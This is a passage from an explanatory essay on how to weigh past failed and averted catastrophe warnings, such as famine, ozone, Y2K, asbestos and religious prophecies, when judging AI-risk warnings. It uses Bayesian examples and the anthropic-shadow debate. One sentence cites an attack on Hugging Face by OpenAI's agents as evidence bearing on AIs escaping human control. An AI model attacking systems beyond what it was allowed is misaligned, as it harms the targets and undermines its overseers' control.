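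Yudkowsky has a point, but people could use his rule to reject almost any reference class. Kahneman's colleagues could also have said that their textbook was special. Anyone who rejects a reference class should have to name a difference that affects the outcome, and should accept that critics may dispute it.

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in a 2021 essay that people stop using the phrase "outside view." He had noticed them applying it to many things besides counting similar cases, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models and distrusting a conclusion because it sounded weird. The research behind the outside view's good reputation, much of it by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, supports counting similar cases and then adjusting the result. It doesn't show that weird-sounding conclusions are false. A critic who appeals to the outside view against AI warnings may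 be doing any of these things, so it is reasonable to ask which.

### Combining a record with specific evidence

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives an exact form to Tetlock's advice to start with similar cases and then adjust. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose that 2 per cent of all the dangers people could worry about are real. Experts issue warnings about 90 per cent of the real dangers and 30 per cent of the unreal ones. In a thousand cases, that makes:

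| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warn | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Experts don't warn | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 312 dangers that experts warn about, 18 are real, so a warning raises the probability from 2 per cent to 5.8 per cent. In symbols, with D for a real danger and W for a warning,

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

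= 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.058.

The next step is easier to calculate with odds. A probability of 2 per cent means odds of 1 to 49. A warning is three times as common when the danger is real (90 per cent against 30), so it has a likelihood ratio of 3 and changes the odds to 3 to 49. If investigators then find further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 30 to 49 and the probability rises to about 38 per cent. If the new evidence were instead ten times as probable when the danger is not real, the probability would fall to 0.6 per cent.

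A history of false alarms can make a warning weaker evidence. If experts warn about 60 per cent of unreal dangers instead of 30, the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and the probability after a warning drops from 5.8 to 3 per cent. If experts warned about everything, a warning would be worthless as evidence, and the probability would only fall back to 2 per cent. To lower it further, a critic would have to show that experts warn less often about real dangers than about unreal ones, or bring evidence about the danger itself.

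Green and Armstrong's 26 cases are all alarms, so the rate of 1/28 already includes the fact that somebody gave a warning. Multiplying those odds by 3 again would count the warning twice. Further evidence about the case can still change the odds. If a person accepts 1/28, including the list's treatment of radon, and then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, she gets 27 per cent. If she starts from Mazur's 58 per cent and finds equally strong evidence in the other direction, she gets 12 per cent. Evidence this strong about the case can matter more than which list she started from.

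Ehrlich's forecast of famine is an example of a warning with strong evidence against it. Suppose a careful reader in 1968 gave even odds to a great famine in the 1970s, and then watched India's wheat harvest grow by two-thirds in five years. If she thought such growth was ten times as likely without a coming famine as with one, she should have lowered her estimate from 50 to 9 per cent, even if she knew nothing about past failed predictions.

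Little of the evidence about AI is so decisive. Someone who believes AI will escape human control would expect incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but so might someone who thinks companies will learn from such accidents in time. If the incident was 90 per cent likely on the first view and 50 per cent on the second, its likelihood ratio is only 1.8. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but the opinions of ten researchers who all rely on the same forecast are not.

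The same test applies to people who dismiss warnings. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi discusses Alexander's fictional security guard at a pillow shop, who hears noises at night and has learned that it is always the wind. Suppose he hears a noise on 200 nights a year and a burglar comes once in 15 years. If he ignores every noise, he will be right 2,999 times out of 3,000. But he would say "it's the wind" whether or not there was a burglar, so his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the owner no information. A critic who has called every alarm of the past fifty years a panic may also have a good record, but for the same reason that record is little help in judging the next alarm.

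## Why the record of past warnings is skewed

The Saturday Evening Post's *Cancelling the Apocalypse* (2020) describes six predictions of the end of the world, all of which failed, as its subtitle indicates. One comes from an 1873 book of visions attributed to Mother Shipton, a sixteenth-century oracle, which gave the date as 1881. Its publisher later admitted inventing the whole book. Another entry covers Harold Camping, a radio evangelist whose predictions ran from 1994 to 2011.

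Nobody could have listed a correct prediction of human extinction among past warnings, because nobody would have survived to do so. Warnings of smaller disasters can also be missing from such lists, either because people heeded them and nothing happened, or because they came true and people no longer think of them as scares.

### Extinction leaves no witnesses

Suppose a thousand worlds each face ten dangers, one after another. Each danger has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each time someone warns that it will. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so about 349 worlds survive. Historians in every surviving world would find ten failed predictions of extinction, the same record they would find if all ten dangers had been imaginary.

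Some people conclude that failed predictions of extinction are worthless as evidence. According to *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job", since people can only notice the predictions that fail. *We Live in the Luckiest Timeline* applies this idea to the Cuban missile crisis and Covid, and claims that people can learn almost nothing about how dangerous these events were from having survived them.

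Those are poor examples, because this distortion affects only predictions of a disaster that nobody would survive. Covid was never going to kill everyone, and a nuclear war in 1962 would very probably have left survivors. The distortion doesn't apply to famine either. If several hundred million people had starved in the 1970s, about three billion others would have known that Ehrlich was right. Defenders of AI warnings therefore can't use the distortion to excuse his failed prediction, or most of the other failures that critics list.

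### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out the effect for natural disasters. "Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers. In the paper's main example, a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

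If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with the disaster in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true chance, P, is (1 − P + PQ) / Q times this share, a factor that grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in risk estimates based on history when the event would certainly wipe them out.

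The paper applies this argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, whose risks scientists estimate at least partly from traces on Earth. If an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had struck recently, no one would be here to find the crater, so the absence of one is weak evidence that such impacts are rare. Evidence from beyond Earth is less affected. For example, astronomers can estimate the danger of a collision with a star by counting the stars near the Sun. The paper barely discusses dangerous technologies, which are too new to have left a long record.

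Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, had already tried to get around this problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). Some people feared that particle accelerators might set off a process that destroyed the planet. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time and that Earth has survived them for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers would find their own planet intact however often such disasters happened. For some scenarios, they could use other planets as evidence instead, since no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole. But this doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical breakdown of space itself that would spread at the speed of light, because nobody could observe it before it reached them.

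For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth. Suppose each soldier on a front will write one letter home, at a random time in a ten-week tour. If the shelling is heavy, few soldiers live long, and most of the letters date from the first days. A letter from the ninth week therefore suggests that the shelling is light. Similarly, if regions of space were often destroyed, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this and estimates of when habitable planets form, they calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Kent (2005) objected that the argument contained a fundamental error, but withdrew his paper two days later.

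Natural collisions are at least a thousand times more frequent than those in accelerators, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not apply to nuclear war, engineered germs or other disasters that become possible only with new technology, so it is no reason to worry less about AI.

### Is survival evidence of safety?

A story that the philosopher John Leslie used in the 1980s, in a debate about why the universe is fit for life, suggests that something is wrong with the anthropic shadow. Fifty marksmen fire at a condemned prisoner, and all of them miss. He could not have observed himself dead, but he would be foolish to learn nothing from being alive, because it is far more likely that the marksmen missed on purpose than by accident.

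In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that people can estimate the risk of deadly events from the historical record in the ordinary way. What people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they couldn't have had different evidence. Among survivors, a quiet history is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, as Ćirković and colleagues say, but surviving for a long time is also evidence that deadly events are rare. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out.

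To illustrate his argument, suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where a supervolcano has a one in two chance of erupting in each period, and 100,000 calm ones, where the chance is one in eleven. On both kinds, people have a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, the results are as follows:

| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
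| Still inhabited | 139 | 39,100 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the past | 54 | 3,860 |

Suppose someone on an inhabited planet digs into the rocks and finds evidence of one eruption in eleven periods. Among inhabited planets, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones have this history, compared with 10 per cent of the calm ones, and this difference is the anthropic shadow. But far more inhabited planets are calm than dangerous, so about 99 per cent of those with this history are calm. The person should therefore take the rock record at face value and put the chance of an eruption in each period close to one in eleven. Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues overlooked the middle row of the table.

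A critic of Thomas might say that a survivor can't treat being alive as a discovery. In reply, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is in no danger and who has studied Earth's history. Jill could have found Earth dead, so its survival is a discovery for her, and she should estimate the eruption rate from the rocks. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, and since that tells him nothing about volcanoes, he should estimate the rate the same way.

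Thomas admits that one of his premises is controversial. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason when the number of observers depends on the event whose probability they are estimating, and some theories give strange answers even for coin tosses. But the case against the shadow doesn't seem to depend on one theory. Toby Crisford had made a similar argument with coins in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), and Jessica Taylor argues in *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too* that a leading rival to Thomas's approach gives the same result. In a later exchange, the economist Philip Trammell said the shadow would require a principle of reasoning that he thinks nobody has defended.

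When Eli Rose (2024) posted Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Scott Alexander asked how it fitted with the fact that most planets can't support life. People usually explain their presence on a rare habitable planet by saying that they couldn't be anywhere else. A plausible answer is that the need for observers explains why people live on a habitable planet, but astronomers know such planets are rare because they can see the barren ones.

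If Thomas is right, as seems likely, the ten failed predictions are some evidence that the risks were small. Of the thousand worlds that faced ten risks of 10 per cent, 349 survive, compared with about 990 of a thousand others that faced ten risks of 0.1 per cent. A survivor who started with even odds between the two groups should now think there is a 74 per cent chance of living in one of the safer worlds, which is a real but not a large change of opinion. Survival is much stronger evidence against a prophet who was certain of extinction on a given date, because nobody would be alive if he had been right. If preachers had been right half the time, only one world in 1,024 would have survived ten of their dates.

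The same reasoning gives strong reassurance about natural disasters. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had posed a one in 14,000 chance of extinction each year, it would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long. But a technology that has existed for only a few years has had little time to do harm, so humanity's long survival is almost no evidence that it is safe.

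### Disasters that people prevented

Predictions of more ordinary disasters can also be missing from the record of true warnings because people believed them and prevented the disaster. Such predictions are called self-defeating. In the Bible, for example, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the inhabitants repent and God spares the city.

Suppose experts give 100 warnings, 20 of them about real dangers, and people act in time to prevent 15 of those 20 disasters. A historian will find five disasters and 95 cases where nothing happened. If he counts every quiet outcome as a false alarm, he will conclude that 5 per cent of the warnings were true, when the right figure is 20 per cent. Anyone deciding whether to pay for prevention needs the higher figure. The lower one is only useful for predicting whether the harm will occur, and only if people keep reacting as they did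 before. A critic who expects society to deal with the danger of AI as it dealt with others is therefore relying on somebody to take the warnings seriously.

The ozone layer is probably the best-documented case. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up there, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would repeatedly destroy ozone without being used up.

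The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 per cent. A sceptic could fairly have called the warnings alarmist at that point. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987. They later strengthened it, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production in 1996.

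In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the model, 17 per cent of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67 per cent by 2065. Summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled across the northern middle latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, but scientists have tested the mechanism behind the prediction. In 1987, they used a research aircraft to take measurements inside the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone dropped sharply just where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Chlorine levels in the atmosphere began to fall in the 1990s, after the treaty, and the Antarctic ozone layer has since shown signs of recovery.

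The figure for 2065 is less secure because it depends on the assumption that governments would have done nothing while two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. Ehrlich made a similar mistake when he underestimated how people would respond as the harm approached. If the diplomats had failed in 1987, they would surely have tried again once the damage was obvious. A safer estimate covers years that have already passed. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013.

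CFCs are on Green and Armstrong's list of 26 failed alarms. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency treats the same gases as a warning that people acted on too late, and expects thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. The agency is right about the harm that happened, but the Montreal Protocol prevented most of the predicted harm, so a list that sorts warnings only into true and false has no good place for this case.

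### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem is much harder to judge. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and calculate that a loan was a century overdue. Programmers had written about this since the 1970s, and the public became alarmed in the 1990s. Some people expected power cuts, grounded aircraft and empty shops. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

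The year-2000 computer faults were real. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his cash registers, which crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. At a hospital in Sheffield, an unrepaired program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in the first months of 2000 and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

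It is unclear whether faults like these would have added up to a disaster. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, and they had no more trouble. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), took this as evidence that most of the repairs had been unnecessary and that it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. He also noted that only 28 per cent of American schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, and that about a million and a half small businesses in the country had done nothing, but they too had little trouble.

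This evidence is good but not conclusive. Countries that spent little also relied less on old computers, and they benefited from fixes that American software companies had made for all their customers. Schools and small businesses mostly used standard software that somebody else had fixed. The comparison is much weaker evidence about large banks with millions of lines of their own code from the 1970s, because hardly any of them left that code alone. The warnings were probably right about big users of old software and mostly wrong about everyone else, and the forecasts of social collapse look false either way.

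### How to test a claim of prevention

Dorothy Martin, who led a small religious group near Chicago, expected a great flood on December 21, 1954. When no flood came, she announced that the group had spread so much light through the night that God had called it off. Leon Festinger and colleagues, who had placed observers in the group, reported this in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Later researchers have disputed much of the book, but Martin's excuse shows the trouble with claims of prevention, which is that anyone whose forecast fails can make one.

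Her claim differs from the ozone claim in ways people can check. Chemists showed how chlorine destroys ozone, first in the laboratory and then over Antarctica, whereas nobody had evidence that sitting up all night stops floods. Ozone loss had also begun before people acted, and it eased afterwards at about the time chemists had predicted. Where a danger threatens many places at once, investigators can compare those that acted with those that did not, as Quiggin did. If otherwise similar places that ignored the warning were just as safe, the remedy wasn't what saved the others.

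A warning is also easier to judge later if the people making it say beforehand what action would prevent the harm. If they warn that "this will happen unless governments cut CFCs", everyone knows which action might later deserve the credit. Ehrlich gave up the defence that action had averted the famines when he wrote that no crash programme could prevent them.

The same test will apply to AI. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, some people will say that safety research and cautious companies prevented one. They will have a much better case if they can point to a dangerous system that developers caught and corrected, or to a similar system elsewhere that caused the damage because nobody corrected it. Otherwise, the lack of a catastrophe should count against their warning to the extent that they thought one likely by then.

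### Warnings that stopped being panics

Few people would put asbestos on a list of panics, though Green and Armstrong do. Factories used the mineral for insulation and fireproofing. Its fibres scar the lungs and cause cancer decades later. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that the dust was harming workers. Government factory inspectors studied the industry thirty years later, and rules to control the dust followed in 1931. Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned the last common type in 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still leads to more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide.

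Leaded petrol has a similar history. American companies began selling it in 1923 because the lead compound in it stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after becoming delirious, and newspapers called the product "loony gas". New York City and some other places banned it. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would come on so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A committee of experts examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study, and sales resumed.

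The fear of leaded petrol was justified, but in 1930 it would have looked like a foolish panic. Newspapers had run lurid headlines and authorities had hastily banned the fuel, yet a government committee had found no reason to prohibit it and millions of drivers seemed well. The United States didn't begin to limit the lead in petrol until 1973. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that childhood exposure before and after that date lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

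| Danger | Early warning | First major limits | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925 | 1973 | 1996 (road vehicles) |
| CFCs, United States | 1974 | 1978 | 1996 |

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Recent alarms are especially hard to judge if the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with lead and asbestos. Some scares that people now laugh at may turn out to be early warnings, but nobody can tell which ones.

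Once a danger is established, it also becomes hard to remember that sensible people doubted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Yudkowsky (2008) describes an experiment in which students read about an obscure war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as much more likely than the other students did. Similarly, the danger of breathing asbestos now seems obvious, so critics trying to recall past alarmists overlook Deane because they see her as a competent inspector, not as an alarmist who happened to be right.

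This skew affects arguments based on the number of failed predictions. Palladium cites "the sheer number of widely expected techno-apocalypses" and looks for a common cause. There may well be one, but people who list expected apocalypses tend to choose those that didn't happen.

Memory can also distort the record in the other direction. Asbestos killed many people and led to lawsuits and a large body of research, so historians went back and found the inspector who had warned about it. If another inspector in 1898 wrote an equally worried report about a dust that turned out to be harmless, it has probably been forgotten. Nobody knows how many forgotten false alarms there are, and they could outnumber the famous ones.

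The European Environment Agency's collections are skewed towards real hazards. Its 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, nearly all of hazards that people recognised too late. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that the first volume neglected false alarms, and it includes Hansen and Tickner's study of 88 of them. It concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. But the editors chose the cases on the advice of colleagues and an academy devoted to environmental and occupational health, who would naturally think of asbestos and mercury first. These histories are valuable for showing how governments and companies ignored good evidence, but like a list of failed prophecies, they can't show how often warnings are true.

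### What a fair list would contain

To find out how often warnings are true, researchers would have to choose them without knowing how they turned out. They could, for example, take every warning of large-scale harm in a national academy's reports between 1950 and 1990, or every one on a newspaper's front page. Before looking up what happened, they would record what each warning predicted, by when, and with how much confidence. Otherwise they could too easily score the warning about acid rain as true because mountain spruces died, or as false because other forests survived.

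The researchers would also need to record what people did about each warning, and to count averted harms separately, with evidence that the action prevented them. Some cases would have to stay undecided. Predictions of extinction need their own count, because no one would be left to record a correct one. The researchers should also look for disasters that came without warning. If experts had missed most of the dangers of the period, their silence about a new technology would be little reason to think it safe.

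Mazur's study comes closest, because he didn't pick the cases himself, but it covers only health risks. It isn't clear that anyone has done the same for warnings of catastrophe. A list of those warnings might be short, and most of its entries might be as hard to score as the year 2000 problem.

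## Whether fears of catastrophe share psychological roots

McKenzie's explanation for the resemblance between Ehrlich and Yudkowsky doesn't depend on counting past alarms. If evolution has made people too ready to see doom, as he thinks, the same cause must lie behind religious end-times, famine scares and the fear of runaway machines, and people of every period must share it. Psychologists and historians have proposed several causes, some of which would work in opposite directions. (Even a proven cause would leave open whether the belief is true, which is a separate problem.)

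### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York, concluded in 1818 that Christ would return in about 25 years. He relied mainly on a verse in the Book of Daniel, which says a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Like many Protestants of his time, Miller thought a day in prophecy stood for a year. He took the cleansing to mean the burning of the earth at Christ's return. He started the count in 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about restoring Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave him 1843.

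By the early 1840s, probably 50,000 Americans or more shared Miller's expectation of the end. He eventually said that it would come by 21 March 1844, and admitted his error when that day passed. He had also overlooked that there was no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 years from 457 BC end in 1844. That summer a preacher called Samuel Snow settled on 22 October, which he believed to be the Jewish Day of Atonement. Some farmers left their crops in the ground, and some shopkeepers closed their shops. Miller accepted the date only about two weeks beforehand.

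Believers later called that day the Great Disappointment. Most drifted away over the following years, and some set new dates. Miller set none, though he kept expecting Christ's return until he died in 1849. A small group decided that the date had been right but that they had misunderstood what would happen. They believed Christ had begun a new stage of his work that day in a sanctuary in heaven, a claim nobody could check. They founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

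Miller showed his calculations and his followers corrected them, but careful arithmetic doesn't make a prediction reliable if the premises are wrong. His followers were disappointed because they had wanted Christ to come, whereas Ehrlich didn't look forward to famine and Yudkowsky doesn't look forward to extinction. A tendency to be afraid therefore explains the Millerites rather poorly, although many of them must have feared for relatives who didn't believe.

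### Cohn's account of medieval movements

The British historian Norman Cohn studied older movements of this kind in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). Between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries, groups in western Europe repeatedly expected God to destroy the wicked and set up a perfect kingdom on earth. Cohn called such groups millenarian if they expected a salvation that was collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. In 1534, Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster, drove out those who refused a second baptism, abolished private money and waited for the end of the world while the bishop's army besieged the city, which fell in 1535.

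Cohn's explanation was social. He thought the most violent movements drew on people who had lost their place in society, such as landless peasants, unemployed journeymen and beggars, especially where trade and population were growing fast. They had no village or guild to support them, and when plague or famine struck, they followed a prophet who told them they were God's chosen. Cohn saw something similar in Nazism and communism. Hughes (2008) goes further and calls the millennial impulse "pancultural", citing Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha.

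Later research has weakened Cohn's picture of who joined these movements. In the 1970s, Karl-Heinz Kirchhoff studied property records from Münster and found that the Anabaptists there were about as well off as the rest of the city. Even if Cohn's account is right, it gives McKenzie's argument little support. It ties belief in the end of the world to conditions that come and go, and the AI researchers who expect a catastrophe are among the best-paid employees in the world.

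### What happened to Dorothy Martin's group

The most famous psychological study of a failed prophecy concerns Dorothy Martin's followers, who expected a rescue by flying saucer as well as the flood of 21 December 1954. Festinger and two fellow psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined her group posing as believers. They were testing a theory about what people do when facts contradict a belief they have staked a great deal on. Festinger called the discomfort this causes cognitive dissonance. He thought believers who had one another's support would keep the belief and try harder to convert outsiders, because every convert makes it feel more credible. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, Martin's followers did this, telephoning the newspapers after the date although they had avoided publicity before it.

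Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, disputes almost all of this after reading Festinger's newly unsealed papers. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) shows that the group was looking for recruits months earlier. In the spring of 1954, Martin reported messages from aliens telling her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers that August. *When Prophecy Fails* claims that apparently none of them printed his letter, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Some of Kelly's other evidence is weaker because it dates from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive as predicted, so Festinger could have counted recruiting on those days as support for his own theory.

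Kelly's evidence about the researchers is more damaging. Martin's followers believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had a special spiritual rank, and he encouraged them. When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his own doubts, and Laughead replied that he had given up too much to stop believing. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Only after that did Martin write down the message that the group's light had saved the world. Another observer faked messages from space. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

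The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in 24 volumes of her teachings. Other groups don't fit Festinger's theory well either. A study of a Pentecostal group in the 1960s found no burst of recruiting after its prophecy failed, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting.

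The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954. Kelly replies in effect that believing in flying saucers isn't the same as believing in the flood Martin predicted. The two claims are compatible, because Martin gave up the prediction and kept the worldview behind it, much as Miller stopped naming dates but went on waiting.

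Psychologists have also studied cognitive dissonance in laboratories, so the theory doesn't depend on this one book, but it has run into problems there too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues repeated a 1983 experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than students who feel they must write. In the new study, free choice made no clear difference, although writing the essay did shift opinions somewhat. Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who defends the theory, complained that a *New Yorker* article about the controversy had left out two experts' criticisms, and attributed the omission to cognitive dissonance.

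Dissonance could at most explain why people keep a belief after it fails, not why they became afraid. Critics who expect AI forecasters to grow more fervent with each missed date also have much less evidence for this than they did before Kelly opened the archive.

### Attention to bad news

Negativity bias is psychologists' term for the tendency of bad things to hold attention and influence judgement more than good things of the same size. Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2019) showed BBC news reports to more than 1,100 people in 17 countries and measured their heartbeat and the sweat on their skin. On average, people reacted more strongly to the bad news, though individuals varied widely. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the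 click rate by about 2.3 per cent.

This probably helps frightening forecasts to spread. An editor who can choose between a scientist predicting mass famine and one predicting adequate harvests has a commercial reason to choose the first. But the effect in headlines is small, and it applies to burglaries and divorces as much as to predictions of catastrophe. It also does less to explain why people believe the warnings they give than why those warnings spread, since Ehrlich was counting people and grain before he appeared on television.

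### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has offered the best-developed evolutionary explanation. He argued in 2001 that natural selection has set fear, pain and nausea to work like smoke detectors. People put up with detectors that react to toast because one that missed a real fire would be much worse.

Suppose an animal at a water hole hears a rustle that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and being caught is equivalent to losing 100,000. If five rustles in every thousand are lions, an animal that always runs uses 100,000 calories over a thousand rustles, while one that never runs loses the equivalent of 500,000. Always running is much better, even though 995 of the 1,000 escapes are unnecessary. It remains the better strategy as long as more than one rustle in a thousand is a lion.

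Martie Haselton and David Buss generalised this reasoning in 2000 as error management theory. When one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than the other over many generations, evolution should favour a bias towards the less harmful mistake. Some experiments fit the theory well. John Neuhoff found in 2001 that listeners judged an approaching sound to stop closer to them than a receding one, even when both stopped at the same distance. This error gives listeners a little more time to get out of the way.

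It is a long way from there to the fear of AI. A rustle is immediate, ancestors met such dangers over and over, and the response is quick and cheap. Nobody's ancestors survived by correctly predicting the extinction of the species, and the beliefs in question come from books and years of argument. The calculation also concerns what the animal does, not what it believes. An animal that knew the chance of a lion to be half a per cent would still do best to run. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this point in 2010, and it means that selection could produce jumpy behaviour without producing exaggerated estimates of danger. (What the same arithmetic implies for policy is another matter.)

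Error management can also make people too hopeful. When failure does little harm and success is worth a lot, as with asking somebody to dance, trying too rarely is a more serious mistake than trying too often. Haselton and Daniel Nettle called their 2006 review of the subject "The Paranoid Optimist" for this reason. Because the theory allows for a bias in either direction, depending on which mistake is more serious, it doesn't support the idea that people have a general tendency to expect doom.

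### Comfort and meaning

People may believe in a coming catastrophe more for comfort than out of fear. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse* (Dein, 2020) collects scholars' accounts of what people gain from believing that the end is near. The historian Richard Kyle thinks such beliefs survive repeated failure because they console people in hard times. Believers can bear a plague or a war if they see it as a sign that their suffering is nearly over. Stephen O'Leary argues that stories about the end give history a direction and the present a purpose. Some secular versions offer a similar hope, with a new economic or political order in place of the New Jerusalem.

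These accounts fit the Millerites much better than the smoke detector principle does. However, they rest on interpretations of texts and movements, not on tests that could have proved them wrong. They also fit secular fears less well. Dein himself observes that as a man-made apocalypse becomes more probable, the stories move away from hope towards the real possibility of self-destruction. The fear of AI is a mixed case because, as Palladium points out, Yudkowsky's theory includes a permanent utopia as well as an extermination. People who work on preventing the extermination may well find the work meaningful, but that doesn't show that they invented the danger.

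### Alarm over new media

Fears of new technology recur so regularly that the psychologist Amy Orben describes them as a cycle in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). The paper begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. Radio ownership in America had grown from 1.5 million sets in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Orben suggests that parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to a radio play, and that they now worry about phones.

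Her cycle has four stages. People become worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to resolve it. The scientists start from scratch because they treat each technology as unlike the last. Their answers arrive too late to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology. Experts kept linking television to violence among the young, for example, after a large 1961 study had found no increase in aggression.

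Unfamiliarity seems to contribute to fears of technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Hardly anyone now complains about writing, as Socrates did, or about the flood of information from the printing press. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes similar cycles of alarm about privacy, from early portable cameras to drones, and suggests that some ethical worries about AI may fade in the same way.

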